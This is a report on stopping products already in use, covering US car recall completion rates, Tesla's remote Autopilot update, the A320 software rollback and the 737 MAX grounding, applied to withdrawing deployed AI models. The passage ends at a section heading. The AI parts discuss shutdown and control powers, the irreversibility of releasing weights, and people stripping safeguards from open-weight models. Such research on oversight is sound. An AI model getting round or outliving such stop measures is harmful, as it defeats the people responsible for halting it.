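# What recalls and remote fleet shutdowns show about stopping deployed AI

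## What it means to stop a system already in use

In June 2026, the AI company Anthropic cut off two of its models for every customer worldwide within hours of receiving a US government order, according to *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI* (Siddiqui, 2026). *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026), by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, reports that about a third of the vehicles recalled in the country between 2012 and 2022 were still unrepaired more than a year later.

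Makers and governments have long had to deal with products that turn out to be dangerous after people have started using them, including cars, aircraft, phones, robotaxis and, more recently, AI models. Testing before release does not remove the need to act later. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gives two reasons why an AI model might become a problem only after release: the tests may miss a danger, or somebody may later make the model more capable, for instance by connecting it to other software tools. In either case someone has to reach a product already in use, and how well that works depends a good deal on who has the product.

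### The vocabulary

A trained AI model is stored as a file of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. A hosted model runs only on computers that its developer or the developer's cloud partners control, and users reach it over a network. An open-weight model has weights that anyone may download and run.

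Researchers define "open-weight" in slightly different ways. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) requires the developer to supply a full account of the model's architecture and working code along with the weights. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, require only the release of the weights. The looser definition is the useful one for the question of stopping a model, because the weights are what the developer cannot get back. People can also create derivative models by training a downloaded model further, merging it with another or compressing it, and deleting the original does not affect these derivatives.

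An over-the-air update changes a product's software through its network connection, without a workshop visit. A rollback returns a system to an earlier software version, which helps only if that version lacks the fault. When a developer cannot tell whether a rollback would solve the problem, O'Brien and colleagues suggest withdrawing previous versions of the model too. Remote disablement switches off a product, or one of its functions, through a network connection. All three depend on a control channel, a connection through which the maker or operator can change or stop the system after delivery.

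A grounding needs no such connection. An authority or operator decides that a type of aircraft or a fleet of vehicles must not run until someone has met a condition, such as completing an inspection. The machine itself doesn't change and would still start if somebody ignored the order.

"Recall" is the word most likely to mislead, because in US vehicle law it means a formal campaign to fix a product already delivered, even if the fix is a software update. In 2021 Tesla updated its Autopilot driver-assistance software to recognise parked emergency vehicles better and filed no recall, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. asks Tesla why it failed to file recall notices* (2021). NHTSA (2021) wrote to the company that a maker who uses an over-the-air update to mitigate an unreasonable safety risk must also file a recall notice. US recall figures therefore include both cars taken to a workshop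 and cars updated remotely.

### Who holds the units

In this section, a unit is a single car, aircraft, phone or running copy of a model. Tse and colleagues point out that many AI safety protocols assume the developer can restrict access, monitor use or roll back a release, and that a developer who publishes a model's weights loses those powers. Control over units in other industries also ranges from full to none, with many cases in between.

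Some operators control every unit and can stop the whole fleet without asking any customer. A robotaxi company owns or manages its cars, and the developer of a hosted model controls the computers that run it or has a contract with the firm that does. But a developer may not control every copy of its model. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to take care wherever a partner company has access to the weights, and one of their hypothetical scenarios involves a model whose weights have leaked.

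In other cases, customers hold the units but the maker can still send them updates or commands, as with phones and recent cars that have a mobile connection. This works only if the unit is switched on and within reach of a network, and the owner may be able to refuse.

Finally, the maker may have no channel to the units customers hold, as with an old car or a downloaded model. It can then only offer a remedy and try to persuade people to take it. NHTSA cannot legally force owners to have a recalled vehicle fixed. Tse and colleagues write that a corrected version of an open-weight model works only where downstream developers choose to adopt it.

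Units can move between these situations, but AI models can move in only one direction. A developer can publish a hosted model's weights at any time, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes such a release as irreversible.

### Four different things people call a stop

Stopping a system means it no longer runs. Stopping one function leaves the rest working. For example, a car maker might disable automated steering and leave the car drivable. Repair removes the fault and keeps the product in service. A ban on new sales does not affect the units customers already have.

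Under Article 3 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, a recall is a measure to get an AI system returned, taken out of service or disabled, whereas a withdrawal keeps a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. A European recall of an AI system therefore aims to end its use, while an American car recall usually ends in a repair, and the owner may keep driving the car until then. In everyday usage, "withdrawing" an AI model often means cutting off existing users, which is closer to what the Act calls a recall. NHTSA notes that US law bars dealers from selling new vehicles with an open recall but, apart from a rule for rental companies, lets them sell used ones.

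Partial stops exist because full ones can cause harm. O'Brien and colleagues write that developers of hosted models can block particular users, cap the number of requests, remove features, forbid certain uses or, in the extreme case, shut the model down. They warn that a shutdown can break applications customers have built on the model, which in some industries could lead to deaths. In one of their scenarios, the developer restricts access for everyone except customers it has approved in advance, such as emergency services.

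Stopping a system can itself do damage, so the condition it ends up in matters. A safe stopping state is a condition in which a stopped system does no further harm, such as a car parked off the road. An aircraft in flight has to land before it reaches one. A robotaxi that stops across a fire station's exit is not in a safe stopping state, because it can still cause harm there. The nearest term in automated driving is "minimal risk condition". BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a collision or other loss when a trip cannot continue. Reducing a risk is a weaker requirement than doing no harm. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) includes an April 2026 proposal on the UN's draft rules, in which the engineering association SAE noted that makers would not have to report a vehicle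 that reached the required condition in an unsafe place.

### How long a stop takes

The time to stop has three parts:

time to stop = detection time + decision time + execution time

Detection time runs from when the product becomes dangerous until someone who can act on the danger learns of it. Decision time runs from then until that person or body commits to a stop. Execution time is how long the stop then takes to reach a stated share of the units, such as 99%, rather than all of them, because the last few may never stop.

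O'Brien and colleagues treat the decision as the first step of execution. The two are worth separating because different people often control them and one can be far slower than the other. NHTSA must investigate a defect before it can try to compel a recall. A review of a sample of its investigations from 2018 and 2019 found that preliminary evaluations stayed open for 617 days on average, against a target of 120, and engineering analyses for 1,001 days, against a target of one year, according to Insurance Journal's *Report Says NHTSA Fails to Meet Internal Timelines in Defect Probes* (2023). A faster repair campaign would not have shortened these investigations. Some of that time arguably counts as detection, since the investigators were still finding out whether a defect existed, and the boundary between detection and decision is unclear in most real cases.

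Automation can leave people with very little to decide when a system needs to be stopped. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that some restrictions on a model should trigger automatically when a failure could unfold quickly, and that people should be able to step in when the preset thresholds miss a problem or the case needs careful thought.

### How much keeps running, and what it costs

The remaining share, R(t), is the fraction of affected units still running unchanged at time t. It starts at 1, stays there while people detect the problem and decide how to respond, and falls as people repair, update or stop units.

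The completion rate is the share of affected units that people have repaired, updated or stopped by a given date. Subtracting it from 1 often doesn't give R(t), because published rates often use a different denominator. In an earlier report to Congress, NHTSA defines the rate as the number of vehicles remedied, divided by the number recalled minus those exported, stolen, scrapped or otherwise unavailable. Suppose a maker recalls 1,000 cars, owners scrap 200 of them unrepaired, and workshops fix 560. The completion rate is 560 out of 800, or 70%. The 240 cars still running unrepaired are 24% of the original 1,000, not the 30% that the completion rate suggests. Exports can cause an undercount instead, because the formula leaves out exported cars that somebody abroad may still be driving.

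A rough estimate of the harm during a stop follows from R(t):

harm ≈ number of units × harm rate per unit per day × area under R(t)

The area under a survival curve up to a chosen date is the average survival time up to that date, a measure that medical statisticians use to compare treatments (Royston and Parmar, 2013, *Restricted mean survival time*). If the curve tracks units still running unchanged instead of patients still alive, the area is the average number of days that a unit runs unchanged up to that date.

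An invented example illustrates the formula. A fleet has 100,000 units, and each causes on average one injury per 100,000 days of running, so the whole fleet averages one injury a day. One stop reaches 99% of the units in a day and then no more. Another reaches 65% in a year. In both, the remaining share, R(t), falls in a straight line. For the fast stop, the area under R(t) over the first year is about half a day for the first day, plus 1% of the other 364 days, or 4.1 days in total. For the slow stop, it is the average of 100% and 35%, times 365 days, or 246 days.

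| Invented example: expected injuries | 99% in a day | 65% in a year |
|---|---|---|
| First year after the order | 4.1 | 246 |
| The same, plus 30 days of detection and decision beforehand | 34.1 | 276 |
| Second year, if nobody stops any more units | 3.7 | 128 |

The slow stop is about 60 times as harmful as the fast one in the first year. Even if all the slow stop's repairs had happened on the first day, the 35% of units left unrepaired would still have caused 128 injuries, so the assumed straight-line pace of repairs doesn't explain the gap. Nearly nine tenths of the fast stop's harm comes from the 1% of units it never reached. Delaying the order by a month multiplies the fast stop's total harm by eight but adds only about an eighth to the slow stop's.

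The formula is crude. It treats every unit as equally dangerous, but the people who ignore a recall or evade an order may be the ones whose units do the most damage. It also assumes a fixed number of units, which is more reasonable for cars than for models that can be copied as files. Tse and colleagues describe how one person can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model and pass the altered version on to many others. The remaining share could then rise after the order.

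The difficulty is greater when a single event would be catastrophic, because the chance of at least one event is then what matters. If events are independent and H is the expected number, that chance is 1 − e^(−H), or 98% when H is 4.1. If each injury in the example were such a catastrophe, the fast stop would be hardly better than the slow one.

### What the evidence can supply

No single kind of evidence covers all of these quantities. Recall statistics, which makers supply, cover millions of vehicles but give only one or two values of R(t), usually from long after the order. They contain little information about detection. NHTSA complains that makers report one combined figure for each campaign, even when it spans several models and years, which makes the worst-served groups hard to identify.

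Case reports on grounded aircraft, halted robotaxis and disabled products have better information on timing, often including the hour of the decision and the hour when the last vehicle stopped. But reporters and investigators mostly write up dramatic cases, so these reports cannot show how often shutdowns succeed. Researchers who repeatedly scan the internet for machines running a faulty program come closest to tracking how the number still in use changes from start to finish, although they miss machines their scans cannot reach.

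Withdrawals of AI models are the most direct evidence on stopping deployed AI, but there are few of them, and much of what outsiders know comes from the companies involved. Legal texts establish who may order a stop and against whom, but not whether it would work. Published analyses can help test whether a comparison between cars and AI models is valid. Exercises can reveal gaps in a plan, such as an unclear line of authority, but their timings are less reliable because participants know that no real customers will lose service.

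## Recall records: how many cars are fixed, by workshops and by remote update

US vehicle recalls provide the largest set of figures on how completely makers can fix a product after selling it. NHTSA (2026) reports 891 recalls in 2025, covering about 29 million vehicles. Most succeed only if owners make and keep a repair appointment. In others, the maker sends an over-the-air update, and the owner has little or nothing to do. Both kinds go through the same paperwork, so they can be compared.

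### From defect report to quarterly count

A recall begins when the maker or NHTSA decides that a vehicle has a safety defect or breaks a federal safety standard. The maker sends NHTSA a report that identifies the vehicles, summarises the danger and describes a free remedy. It then has 60 days to write to the owners by first-class mail. If the remedy isn't ready by then, the maker must send an interim letter, and a second one when it is. It must also tell NHTSA how many vehicles it has fixed, every quarter for two years and then yearly for three more, according to NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025).

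The 60-day limit on the letter doesn't apply to the repair. NHTSA's *Annual List of Recall Completion Rates* notes that a recall never formally ends. Owners can therefore still bring in their cars after the maker has stopped reporting.

For its statistics, NHTSA treats a recall as mature at the fifth quarterly report. In the 2025 study, it counts those quarters from the date the remedy became available. An owner who waits a year for parts and gets the repair 14 months after they arrive counts the same towards the completion rate as one who gets it in the first week. The rate is therefore a poor measure of how quickly cars are fixed.

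### What the completion rate leaves out

The completion rate excludes vehicles that makers report as exported, stolen, scrapped or otherwise unavailable. According to NHTSA, vehicles count as fixed if a dealer inspected them and found they needed no repair, or if they were returned to inventory.

Carmakers reasonably leave scrapped cars out of the calculation, but some of the cars they remove are still on the road. States have different rules on scrapping cars and on marking damaged cars' ownership papers, and the resulting confusion causes some usable vehicles to be labelled unreachable. One organisation that NHTSA consulted found this had happened to as many as half of vehicles in transit.

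Leaving unreachable cars out of the completion rate can hide many unrepaired ones. In an invented example, a maker recalls 1,000 cars, writes off 300 as unreachable and fixes 560 of the other 700. The completion rate is 80%, and 140 cars apparently still need repair. If half of the 300 are still in use, 290 unrepaired cars are on the road, or 34% of the 850 still running. The maker could also raise its rate without fixing any more cars by classifying more of them as unreachable.

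NHTSA can't verify the counts used to calculate the rate. Makers don't have to supply enough detail for the agency to check how many vehicles they have repaired, and it can't independently confirm how many were exported, stolen or scrapped.

### How many cars get fixed

NHTSA reported in April 2026 that recalls begun between 2012 and 2022 had an average completion rate of 65.8%. Its 2025 study, which covers only light vehicles and starts with recalls from 2010, gives a rate of 61% for the major makers. The yearly rates range from 52% for recalls issued in 2015 to 69% for those issued in 2022.

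Both averages give every vehicle equal weight, so large recalls count for more. NHTSA gives the example of two Fiat Chrysler recalls from 2020. One fixed all of its roughly 700 vehicles, and the other fixed 86% of about 3,000. The simple average of the two rates is 93%, but only 89% of the vehicles were fixed. More than a quarter of recalls involve fewer than 600 vehicles, while the largest involved over 5 million, so a few very large recalls can move the national figure.

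Newer cars are much more likely to be fixed. Where the oldest vehicle in a recall was no more than three years old, makers fixed 84.1% of the recalled vehicles. Newer cars go back to the dealer for servicing and warranty work, and the dealer usually has the buyer's contact details. As cars get older, they change hands and their owners tend to use other garages.

The 2025 study's figures for older vehicles are less trustworthy. Its table gives 34.2% for recalls where the oldest vehicle was four to nine years old and 62.6% where it was ten or older, although the text says that rates decline with age. The table also conflicts with the study's appendix, which breaks down the same recalls by model year. For recalls issued in 2021, the table gives 60.9% for the ten-and-over group, but no model year old enough to belong to that group exceeded 57.6% in the appendix, and an average can't be higher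 than every number in it. The 2022 figures have the same problem, with 66.2% in the table and a maximum of 62.5% in the appendix. The two rows may have been swapped, which would make the rate 62.6% for the middle group and 34.2% for the oldest, but this is only a guess, and neither figure is safe to quote as printed.

Fewer vehicles also tend to get fixed when the remedy is delayed. Makers that offer a remedy within 60 days can expect to fix roughly 80% of the vehicles, compared with roughly 50% if the remedy takes a year. NHTSA suspects that owners lose patience or interest when they ask for a repair and can't get one. But slow recalls also tend to be larger. Between 2021 and 2025, 79% of vehicle recalls had a remedy within about two months, but these covered only 53% of the recalled vehicles, according to NHTSA's annual figures. Some of the difference in completion may therefore come from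 differences between the recalls themselves rather than from the delay.

NHTSA built a statistical model that predicts a recall's completion rate from the age of the oldest vehicle, the maker and the delay. Its predictions were within 10 percentage points of the actual rate for 61% of the recalls. Much is left unexplained, and the agency has no data on owners' incomes, where they live or how dangerous they think the fault is.

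### Owners the letter never reaches

Recall letters can fail to reach the person who has the car. According to NHTSA, one manufacturer found that around 45% of owners with open recalls might not have been receiving its notices. In older campaigns, up to 30% of the unrepaired vehicles change owner or address in a year. One pilot project that sent people door to door found that nearly half of the registration details were wrong.

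Even so, car makers have better recall records than most manufacturers. Completion rates for child seats, tyres and other equipment stayed below 40% every year from 2021 to 2023. NHTSA attributes the difference mainly to vehicle registration, which makes car owners easier to find than child seat owners.

The Takata recalls combined most of these difficulties. Takata supplied air bag inflators that could explode and throw metal fragments into the cabin, and replacing them became the largest vehicle recall in US history. The recall included cars up to 20 years old, and there were not enough replacement parts. NHTSA found that by the fifth quarterly report, Mercedes-Benz had fixed 12.2% of its Takata vehicles on average, compared with 70.2% in its other recalls. Honda's two figures were much closer together, so age and parts shortages did not lower every maker's repair rate equally.

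Carmakers classified up to 30% of vehicles in the Takata recall as unreachable. Some had left the country, some were broken down on private land, and others had been destroyed without any paperwork. The completion formula excludes unreachable vehicles, so the completion rate for such a campaign can leave out almost a third of the fleet.

Completion of the Takata recall improved markedly after 2018, which NHTSA attributes to its own requirements for the campaign and to more outreach and incentives. Letters from state motor vehicle departments produced repair rates two to three times as high as makers' notices alone. In Virginia, emails to holders of road-toll accounts did eight to ten times as well as other methods. Interviews help explain why a familiar sender and a blunter message might matter. Some owners who had received several notices couldn't remember any, and many thought the air bag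 might only fail to inflate. The letters and emails were pilot projects rather than controlled experiments, and NHTSA notes that the field lacks peer-reviewed research linking particular messages to repairs.

Australia temporarily barred unrepaired Takata cars from registration and reached a completion rate of 99.9%, which NHTSA credits to the ban. NHTSA doesn't say how scrapped and missing cars were counted, which could change the Australian figure considerably in a fleet this old. Still, the case suggests that a low American completion rate is partly due to letting owners choose whether to get the repair.

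### Tesla's Autopilot recall, quarter by quarter

Over-the-air updates remove the need for a workshop appointment, and often the need to find the owner. By NHTSA's counts, makers used them for all or part of the remedy in recalls covering about 21 million vehicles between 2021 and 2025, roughly one in seven of the vehicles recalled. National completion rates have not risen steadily as a result. They averaged 73.0% for recalls issued in 2018, 61.5% for 2021 and 73.4% for 2024. The US government's audit office, GAO, noted in *Vehicle Safety* (2024) that such updates could change what determines repair rates, and recommended that NHTSA study those factors regularly. NHTSA agreed, but the recommendation was still open in January 2026.

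The best-documented example is recall 23V838, which concerns Autopilot, Tesla's combination of adaptive cruise control and automatic steering. NHTSA had been investigating crashes involving Autopilot since August 2021. Tesla filed the recall on 12 December 2023 after discussions with the agency, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). The reason for the recall was that Autopilot's controls might not do enough to keep drivers from misusing it. The recall covered every Tesla model with any version of the system.

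Tesla's counts appear in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). The last three columns below are calculated from those counts and the recall's total of 2,031,220 cars.

| End of | Cars updated | Cars left | Share of fleet left | Share of previous remainder fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 1,821,966 | 209,254 | 10.3% | n/a |
| June 2024 | 1,917,593 | 113,627 | 5.6% | 46% |
| September 2024 | 1,982,431 | 48,789 | 2.4% | 57% |
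| December 2024 | 1,993,517 | 37,703 | 1.9% | 23% |
| March 2025 | 1,998,849 | 32,371 | 1.6% | 14% |
| June 2025 | 2,002,587 | 28,633 | 1.4% | 12% |
| September 2025 | 2,005,634 | 25,586 | 1.3% | 11% |
| December 2025 | 2,007,492 | 23,728 | 1.2% | 7% |

By Tesla's fifth report, when NHTSA would consider the recall mature, 98.4% of the cars had the update. The national average of 65.8% is an imperfect comparison because it includes many old vehicles and many mechanical faults. The 84.1% rate for recalls of vehicles up to three years old is a tougher standard, although Tesla's recall went back to 2012 models. Tesla left 1.6% of its cars unfixed, about a tenth of the 15.9% left unfixed in those recalls.

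The quarterly reports don't show how quickly the update reached most of the cars. The first count is for the end of March 2024, 110 days after the filing, when nine tenths of the cars already had it. If almost all of those updates had gone through on the first day, cars without the update would have accumulated about 63,000 car-years in use or in storage during the 110 days. If they had all gone through on the last day, the figure would be about 612,000. The remaining cars added only about 101,000 over the following 21 months, assuming a steady pace between counts. The reports therefore lack detail for the period that could matter most. They also start after more than two years of investigation, during which the whole fleet had the old controls.

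### Why the last cars are slow

If every remaining car had the same chance of getting the update each quarter, the share of remaining cars fixed per quarter would stay roughly constant. If it had stayed at the 46% recorded for the spring of 2024, about 2,900 cars would have been left at the end of 2025. The actual number was 23,728, about eight times as many.

The simplest explanation for the slowdown is that some cars were always more likely to be updated than others. Cars that people drive often and park within reach of a network get updates early, so those still waiting are increasingly cars in storage, cars with a broken connection and cars whose owners keep putting off the installation. The overall pace can therefore slow even if each car's chance of being updated stays the same. The counts can't show how many cars are in each group or why the pace rose to 57% in the summer of 2024 before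 dropping. Tesla may have made the update available to some cars later than to others.

Some of the 23,728 cars probably no longer exist. Tesla reported none as scrapped, stolen, exported or unreachable, which is hard to believe for two million cars over two years. Counting wrecked cars as unfixed would make the recall look less complete than it was. Carmakers introduce the opposite error when they write off cars that are still running.

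Two later Tesla recalls also slowed down after a fast start. One corrected software that might not detect an unlatched bonnet. By the middle of 2026, Tesla had updated 1,836,632 of 1,849,638 cars, leaving 0.7%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V554* (2026). Over the previous year, it had fixed between 11% and 17% of the remaining cars each quarter. The other recall concerned power steering in 376,241 cars from the 2023 model year. The first quarterly report showed all but 758 of them fixed, and a year later 528 were left, according to NHTSA (2026). Tesla submitted that first report about four months after the quarter ended and gave the same number for the next quarter, so the count may belong to a later date. Still, only 0.1% of these nearly new cars were left, against 1.2% in a fleet going back to 2012, which fits the general pattern that older vehicles are harder to reach,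 even by remote update.

### A car can get the update and still be dangerous

The quarterly counts record whether a car received the remedy, not whether the remedy worked. NHTSA opened a query into the Autopilot recall, RQ24009, on 25 April 2024, after it identified 20 crashes involving cars with the update and had concerns about its own preliminary tests (NHTSA, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024).

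Part of the remedy also required the owner to opt in, and a driver could easily reverse it. This part was apparently a setting for whether one pull of a lever or two switched on Autopilot. Drivers could change the setting while driving, and CBT News reports that the new option was not the default after the recall. Tesla intended the remedy partly to reduce mode confusion, in which a driver is mistaken about which functions are on. The table above counts a car as remedied whether or not its driver ever used the option.

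The 20 crashes show that completing the update did not settle the safety question, but they don't prove that the update failed. The opening document gives no crash rate from before the recall to compare them with, and it lists no injuries among the 20. NHTSA's earlier investigation had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part, but over a longer period.

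A little arithmetic shows why effect can matter more than reach. Let R be the remaining share and e the fraction of the danger that a remedy removes from each car that gets it. If all cars were equally dangerous to begin with, then:

share of the original danger left = R + (1 − R) × (1 − e)

A hypothetical remote update that reaches 98.8% of the cars but removes only half the danger in each would leave about 51% of the total danger. A workshop repair that works perfectly but reaches only 65.8% of the cars would leave 34%. Improving the remote update could remove much more of the danger than sending the same update to the last 1.2% of cars, which would remove only about 0.6%.

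Tesla sent further updates that seemed to address NHTSA's concerns but did not make them part of the recall, so the quarterly figures don't show how many cars received them. The agency wanted to know why Tesla had left them out.

NHTSA does not appear to have published a closing document for RQ24009 by early December 2026, so the query is probably still open more than two and a half years after it began. That would be long but not extraordinary, since a separate query into loss of power brake or steering assistance after another recall ran from February 2024 to May 2026 (NHTSA, *Closing Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers*, 2026).

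Some remote fixes end without a dispute. Quartz (2026) reported that in June 2026 NHTSA closed its engineering analysis of the Tesla power steering fault, which the company had addressed with a software update. But NHTSA has opened a query into a Waymo robotaxi recall. Every affected vehicle had the update by 17 November 2025, and most of the reported incidents came after that date.

### A USB stick and a rollback

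Software recalls are not always carried out by remote update. In July 2015, Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles after two security researchers took control of a moving Jeep Cherokee through its mobile connection. The company had no way to deliver the repair over that connection, so it posted USB sticks to owners, who could install the corrected software themselves or ask a dealer to do it. As a faster measure, it said it had also blocked the route of attack within the mobile network, which required nothing from owners. While it held, the block protected cars whose owners never installed the update, but it left the faulty software in place.

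Tesla's rollback in October 2021 was much quicker. The company had released version 10.3 of its Full Self-Driving test software to a limited group of owners, and some cars began giving false collision warnings or braking unexpectedly. Within about a day Tesla was returning cars to an earlier version, and it released a corrected version soon afterwards. It then filed a recall covering nearly 12,000 cars, though it had not filed one for its emergency-vehicle update.

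This case was easy because the faults were obvious to drivers, the group was small, its members had signed up to test software, and Tesla had a recent version without the new fault. None of that was true of the later Autopilot recall, which covered every version of Autopilot, so Tesla had no earlier one to go back to.

### Most recalled cars stay on the road

Makers recalled 153 million vehicles between 2021 and 2025, according to NHTSA's figures. For about 9.5 million of them, or around 6%, makers advised owners either to stop driving or to park outside and away from buildings. The share is slightly lower if some vehicles came under both warnings. Owners told only to park outside could still drive.

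In the Autopilot recall, Tesla added controls and warnings but let drivers keep using their cars and Autopilot, so most owners had little reason to keep their cars offline. An update that switched off a feature they had paid for might well leave more cars without the update, belonging to the people most determined to keep using the feature.

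## Grounded aircraft: fast execution after slow or fast decisions

Most owners of a recalled car can keep driving it until they have it repaired, but airlines often can't delay repairs this way. When an aviation authority learns of a dangerous fault, it can issue an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to inspect, repair or change every affected aircraft by a deadline. If the deadline is "before next flight", the directive in effect grounds the aircraft.

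In three well-known cases since 2018, the affected aircraft stopped flying within a day or two of the order. But the orders came anywhere from less than a day to more than four months after the first sign of trouble.

### The Airbus A320 rollback

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly dropped its nose while cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air. It lost about 100 feet, 22 people suffered minor injuries and the crew diverted to Tampa, according to NTSB Reports (2025), a site that republishes US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) records. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a summary by the French investigation agency BEA, says the autopilot corrected the dive after four or five seconds. The suspected cause was one of the aircraft's two elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which turn the pilots' commands into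 movements of the surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft.

AirlineGeeks' *A320's Sudden Descent Linked to Faulty Computer* (2025) reported on 5 November that JetBlue had replaced the faulty computer and returned the aircraft to service. It took about three more weeks to establish that thousands of other aircraft might have the same weakness. Investigators sent the aircraft's ELACs to their manufacturer, Thales, for examination, while Airbus reviewed the design of the flight-control system. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in ELACs running a software version called L104. In the worst case, the elevators could move without a command and overstress the aircraft's structure.

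Airbus told airlines on Friday 28 November to remove L104 before each affected aircraft's next flight, in its *Alert Operators Transmission A27N022-25* (2025), signed at 17:11 Central European Time. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) made the work compulsory the same day. EASA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2025-0268-E* (2025) banned passenger flights by unmodified aircraft after 23:59 UTC on 29 November, about 32 hours after the alert was signed. The decision was also quick, coming shortly after a possible but unproven link to the software emerged late that week, according to the Reuters report in Dawn's *Airbus says most of its recalled 6,000 A320 jets now modified* (2025).

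Nearly all the exposure to the fault after the JetBlue incident therefore came before the alert. If 6,000 aircraft had the faulty version throughout, they accumulated about 174,000 aircraft-days in the 29 days between the incident and the alert. If every airline had then waited until the deadline to comply, the 32 hours would have added 8,000 more, less than 5% of the total.

The fix was a rollback to the previous version, L103+, which did not have the weakness. A mechanic checks which version is on both ELACs, opens a circuit breaker and loads L103+ onto the first computer by cable from a portable data loader. After confirming the new part number, the mechanic closes that breaker, opens another and repeats the process for the second computer. Airbus allowed three work-hours per aircraft, and American Airlines expected to need about two, according to *Airbus issues major A320 recall after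 flight-control incident* (Hepher, Lampert and Catchpole, 2025).

Someone has to carry the data loader into the cockpit, which Dawn describes as a precaution against cyberattack. Without a remote route, an intruder would find it much harder to send bad software to thousands of aircraft at once, but Airbus also couldn't send the replacement software remotely. At three hours each, 6,000 aircraft would need 18,000 hours of work, but hundreds of airlines and other operators could do it in parallel.

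At least one large airline had too few data loaders for the dozens of aircraft it needed to update. Other aircraft couldn't take the software by cable because the aircraft or its computers lacked a data-loading function, so airlines had to replace both ELACs. Airbus introduced data loading for these computers in 2009, according to its *A320 Family Aircraft configuration*. *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (Kammel and Philip, 2025) reported an early estimate that about 1,000 older aircraft would need new hardware. Dawn's industry sources later said the number was lower.

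Although aircraft are closely tracked, Airbus also didn't know exactly which ones had L104, because airlines report software changes with a delay. The alert listed aircraft configurations but no serial numbers, and engineers spent about a day identifying the individual aircraft. American first counted 340 affected aircraft and then 209.

By Monday 1 December, fewer than 100 of around 6,000 potentially affected aircraft still needed the work, according to Airbus (2025). That is less than 1.7%, although the true share may be a little higher because some of the 6,000 needed no change. The figure comes from the manufacturer, and airlines had a week after finishing an aircraft to report the work.

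The repair count understates how completely the order worked. On Sunday afternoon, after the deadline, JetBlue still had 50 of its 150 affected aircraft to modify, according to FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue*. By the measure used for car recalls, the repair was only 67% complete, but none of the unmodified aircraft were still flying.

### Was it a grounding?

News outlets disagreed about whether the order was a grounding. ch-aviation (2025), an airline data company, wrote that the aircraft types "have not been grounded", because A320s with a good ELAC kept flying. Its other report, *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s* (2025), said that any aircraft not modified by the deadline would be grounded. FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update* called the order an "extraordinary temporary grounding" of half the world's A320-family fleet.

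The disagreement is largely about whether "grounded" applies to an aircraft type or to an individual aircraft. The order grounded every affected aircraft that missed the deadline, but many others never missed a flight. Wizz Air had finished the required work by the morning of 29 November, and IndiGo had by then nearly finished it on about 200 aircraft without cancelling any flights. "Half the fleet grounded" therefore poorly describes what passengers experienced, although it describes the legal threat fairly well.

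In rolling back L104, airlines gave up an intended safety improvement to remove a newly found danger. FlightGlobal's full headline describes L104 as an update designed to protect against in-flight loss of control. The paperwork continued long after the weekend. In July 2026, EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) replaced the emergency order, defined the affected computers more clearly, accepted newer replacements and required changes to flight manuals.

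### The Boeing 737 MAX: two crashes and 20 months

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the Java Sea about 11 minutes after take-off. All 189 people on board died, according to a U.S. House of Representatives hearing memo (2019). Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, also a MAX, crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board, the Flight Safety Foundation reported. In both crashes, bad sensor data triggered MCAS, an automatic system that pushed the aircraft's nose down.

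Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) acted after the first crash but left the MAX flying. Boeing sent operators a bulletin eight days later, and the FAA's emergency directive did not mention MCAS, according to FlyerTalk's *DOT Inspector General Report Highlights 737 MAX Problems*. The directive covered how crews should respond to the symptoms, so an airline could comply fully and still fly aircraft with the same faulty design.

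After the second crash, other countries grounded the MAX before the United States did. China and Indonesia grounded it on 11 March, the EU and several others on 12 March, and Canada on 13 March, shortly before the American order, which FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2022) dates to the same day. AVweb's *FAA Brass Overruled Engineers On MAX Grounding* describes the United States as the last country to ground the aircraft.

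The FAA said it waited because officials wanted more detailed data before deciding, according to AVweb's report on a 2023 review by the transport department's inspector general. Some of the agency's engineers in Seattle thought the similarities between the crashes were reason enough to ground the aircraft. The Independent reported that one engineer had made a preliminary risk estimate, which an FAA official said implied a 25% chance of another accident within 60 days if nobody changed the aircraft. The engineer never completed the analysis, and managers did not review it, because detailed flight data was lacking.

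At a constant rate, a 25% chance over 60 days is about 1.4% over the three days between the second crash and the US order, and 47% over the 132 days between the two crashes. The comparison is rough because the estimate was preliminary and drew on the second crash, and the fleet was smaller in late 2018. It still suggests that the widely criticised three-day delay was much less risky than leaving the MAX in service after the first crash.

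The inspector general found that the FAA followed its usual process when it waited for data, but called that process outdated, according to KTVZ (2023). If so, the delay was due at least partly to the process, not just to hesitant officials. A process that requires detailed flight data before a grounding will tend to be slow just after a crash, when investigators are still recovering that data.

The grounding lasted 20 months. The FAA lifted its order on 18 November 2020 (FAA, 2021), but before resuming flights, airlines had to make the design changes, get new pilot training approved and do maintenance on the parked aircraft. Other countries also had to make their own decisions. 2LT's *Some US FAA staff said Boeing 737 MAX should be grounded* puts the cost to Boeing at more than $20 billion.

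Airbus could later roll back the A320's software, but Boeing had no earlier MAX software known to be safe, because MCAS had been part of the MAX from the beginning. Boeing redesigned the flight-control software to use both of the aircraft's flight control computers at once, and regulators then tested it. Stopping either aircraft took little time, but the A320 could return within hours because a good version of its software already existed.

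### The door plug: an order within a day

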